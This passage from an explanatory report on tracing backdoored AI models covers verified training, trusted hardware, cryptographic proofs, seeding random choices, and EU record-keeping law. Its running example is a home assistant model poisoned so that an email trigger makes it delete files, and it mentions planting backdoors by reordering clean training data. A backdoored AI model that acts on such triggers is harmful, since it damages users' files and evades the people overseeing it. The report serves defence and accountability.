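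In a test on Qwen3, this required 14.3% more computation. Saving records every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage almost 2,000-fold, and none of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded.

Random checks can still miss a brief change. If the company tampers with one interval in 1,000 and the checkers repeat 20, they have a 2% chance of catching it. Su and colleagues would have the company put down a deposit that it loses if it fails a check. But with a 2% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be about 50 times what the company stood to gain from cheating. Checks are more powerful after an incident, when investigators could repeat all 1,000 intervals if the company still had the records.

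Passing the check means the company followed the customer's instructions in the parts the checkers repeated. If the dataset already contained poisoned examples, a company that trained the model honestly would produce a backdoored model and still pass.

The second approach uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loads at launch, so someone elsewhere can check what is running. If that software hashes the training data and the finished weights, the signed record can link the two. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests using such evidence in court after a self-driving car crashes, to show that auditors had tested the same model that was driving. The German company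 could use this evidence to show that it had scanned the exact file it shipped.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection adds under 7% overhead to running a model with 8 billion weights and close to none for one with 70 billion. Training takes much more memory than running a model, and developers train large models on many machines at once, not all of which have the protection.

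Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, train on ordinary hardware and use protected hardware only to repeat small blocks of the training, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The whole model therefore doesn't have to fit in protected memory, but each individual array of weights does. The researchers had not come across a model with an array too large to fit. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) similarly keeps the random choices and the model's state on protected hardware and sends the heavy calculation elsewhere.

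However, everyone involved has to trust the hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) warns that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorised or an attacker extracted it from the chip. Chip designers have also accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The evidence is therefore least reliable when it comes from someone who trains at home, because they have physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

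A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which model gave a particular reply. It worked on a model with 400 billion weights, but needed about 72 times the usual computation per chip. With such a system, the German company could have proved that the command to delete the files came from its model and not from someone who had broken into the server.

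Proving how a model was trained is much harder. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the proof also has to cover the adjustments to the weights, the training program's internal records and the random selection of examples. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Jin and colleagues mention a system for language models that can prove only the training of adapters.

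Liang and colleagues consider a full proof impractical for large language models with current techniques, so they prove test results instead. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Committing first stops the developer from tailoring the model to the test. But the score doesn't show which data produced the model, and it wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the questions.

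### Why the random choices matter

A check of the training also has to cover its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data. Some of the cryptographic backdoors depend entirely on random numbers that the attacker chooses.

Recording these choices isn't enough, because a trainer could choose numbers that suit an attack and then record them accurately. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes calculating them from a starting number, or seed, that the trainer can't freely choose:

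seed = public function of (dataset, public random number)

starting weights and data order = public functions of the seed

The trainer should commit to the dataset before anyone draws the public random number. Otherwise, the trainer could keep making trivial changes to the dataset until the formula gave a convenient order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) argues that public randomness also makes it much harder to forge a training record afterwards, because the forger can't choose which examples go into each step.

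### The home assistant with records

The measures would help the German company with different parts of its investigation:

| Measure | What the company could learn | Attribution question | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Whether a file changed after its maker signed it | Component, and sometimes culprit | Who controlled the key, and whether the signed file was clean |
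| Bill of materials | Which models and datasets to test | Component | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Kept versions and logs | When the behaviour appeared | Component | Who wrote the bad examples |
| Repeatable compression | Whether the compression step added anything | Component | Whether the original weights were clean |
| Verified training | Whether the hobbyist used the published dataset as stated | Component, and sometimes culprit | Who poisoned the dataset |
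| Upload and login records | Which account supplied a file | Culprit | Whether someone had hijacked the account |

Suppose every party had used all of these records and checks. The company gives the email to each saved version and finds that the base model ignores it but the hobbyist's model tries to delete files. Verified training shows that the hobbyist used the published dataset and added nothing. The company searches the dataset, finds replies that delete files, and sees from the signature that they were already there when the author signed the dataset.

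The dataset's author is now the main suspect, but might have copied the examples from someone else. None of the measures directly establishes intent. A signed statement could still be useful evidence, for example if the author had claimed in it to have written every reply personally.

Suppose the account that made the merge kept no records, while everyone else kept perfect ones. The email doesn't trigger the backdoor in either the base model or the hobbyist's model. The backdoor could have come from the other public model, which nobody can name, or from the merge, the compression or the template. It might even have been dormant in the hobbyist's model. Without the merge records, the company can't repeat the merge to find out, so it can't identify the component responsible.

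When many parties contribute to a model, gaps in the records are likely. If four contributors supplied data or weights, and each had an 80% chance of keeping good records, independently of the others, the chance that all four did would be 41% (0.8⁴). Partial records still help, because they can clear some of the people involved and narrow the search.

### What EU law requires in advance

EU law already requires some of these records, mainly from companies. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A provider must:

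- document the model's training and testing, and give this to regulators on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights and information about their design and use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The other two still apply, but the public summary is too general for tracing most poisoned data. For text collected from the web, the Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, so a small site hosting a poisoned page might never appear.

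Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The hobbyist's fine-tuning would fall far below that, and merging uses almost no computing power. The dataset's author doesn't supply a model. The act therefore probably requires no records from the three contributors who are hardest to trace.

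Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with these duties. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that models from signatories scored 45.1% for openness about training and data, compared with 51.2% for other models. This is probably because more of the non-signatories' models were open-weight. The scores also don't cover what companies have given regulators in private.

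The Cyber Resilience Act affects the German company more directly. It covers software products and the online services they depend on, and most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, take care when choosing outside components (including free ones), deal with vulnerabilities and keep a software bill of materials. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

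If the company launches the assistant in early 2027, most of the later duties will apply only if the company substantially modifies the product after the December deadline. The reporting duty applies either way. Volunteers who publish free software outside a commercial activity are exempt, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties.

The required bill of materials might not help much with tracing. It only has to cover the product's top-level components, so the German company could list only the package it downloaded. The act also doesn't settle whether weights or a dataset count as software components.

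### Objections to requiring records

Cost is a good argument against requiring every record and check from every contributor. A volunteer can sign a model and list the models it was built from in a few minutes, but would struggle to pay for verified training. It would be reasonable to expect more of a company whose product can delete customers' files. Sharing sites could also automate some steps, such as recording the hash of every upload and asking which models it was built from.

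Contributors may have good reasons to use pseudonyms, such as an employer or government that disapproves of their work. If they sign everything with the same key, users can still judge their past work. This protects users less than a real name would, since a culprit can abandon one key and create another, or spend years building trust as Jia Tan did. An integrator could therefore accept pseudonymous work for a low-risk product but require a known supplier for one that controls people's files.

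Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets. Publishing the hash of a large private dataset reveals almost nothing about its contents, but lets a court or auditor check later that the developer has handed over the same data. Jin and colleagues' method lets a customer check the training without seeing the weights. Su and colleagues' checkers, however, may need to see the data, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a system in which an auditor needs the weights.

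False assurance is harder to deal with. A customer may assume that a model is safe because it has a valid signature and a bill of materials. Suppliers might also fill in the forms without providing useful information, as the placeholder descriptions in Erfan and colleagues' study suggest. Even passing the public test suite for the hardware standard that Help Net Security describes doesn't show that a particular machine is secure, because the suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on graphics chips.

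Suppliers can reduce this danger by saying exactly what each check covered. Integrators still need to test the model, limit what it can do and monitor it in use. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a model's origin and continuing to monitor it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in models, which it developed with Microsoft and others. If the German company skipped such tests because its package had a valid signature, the signature would have made its customers less safe.
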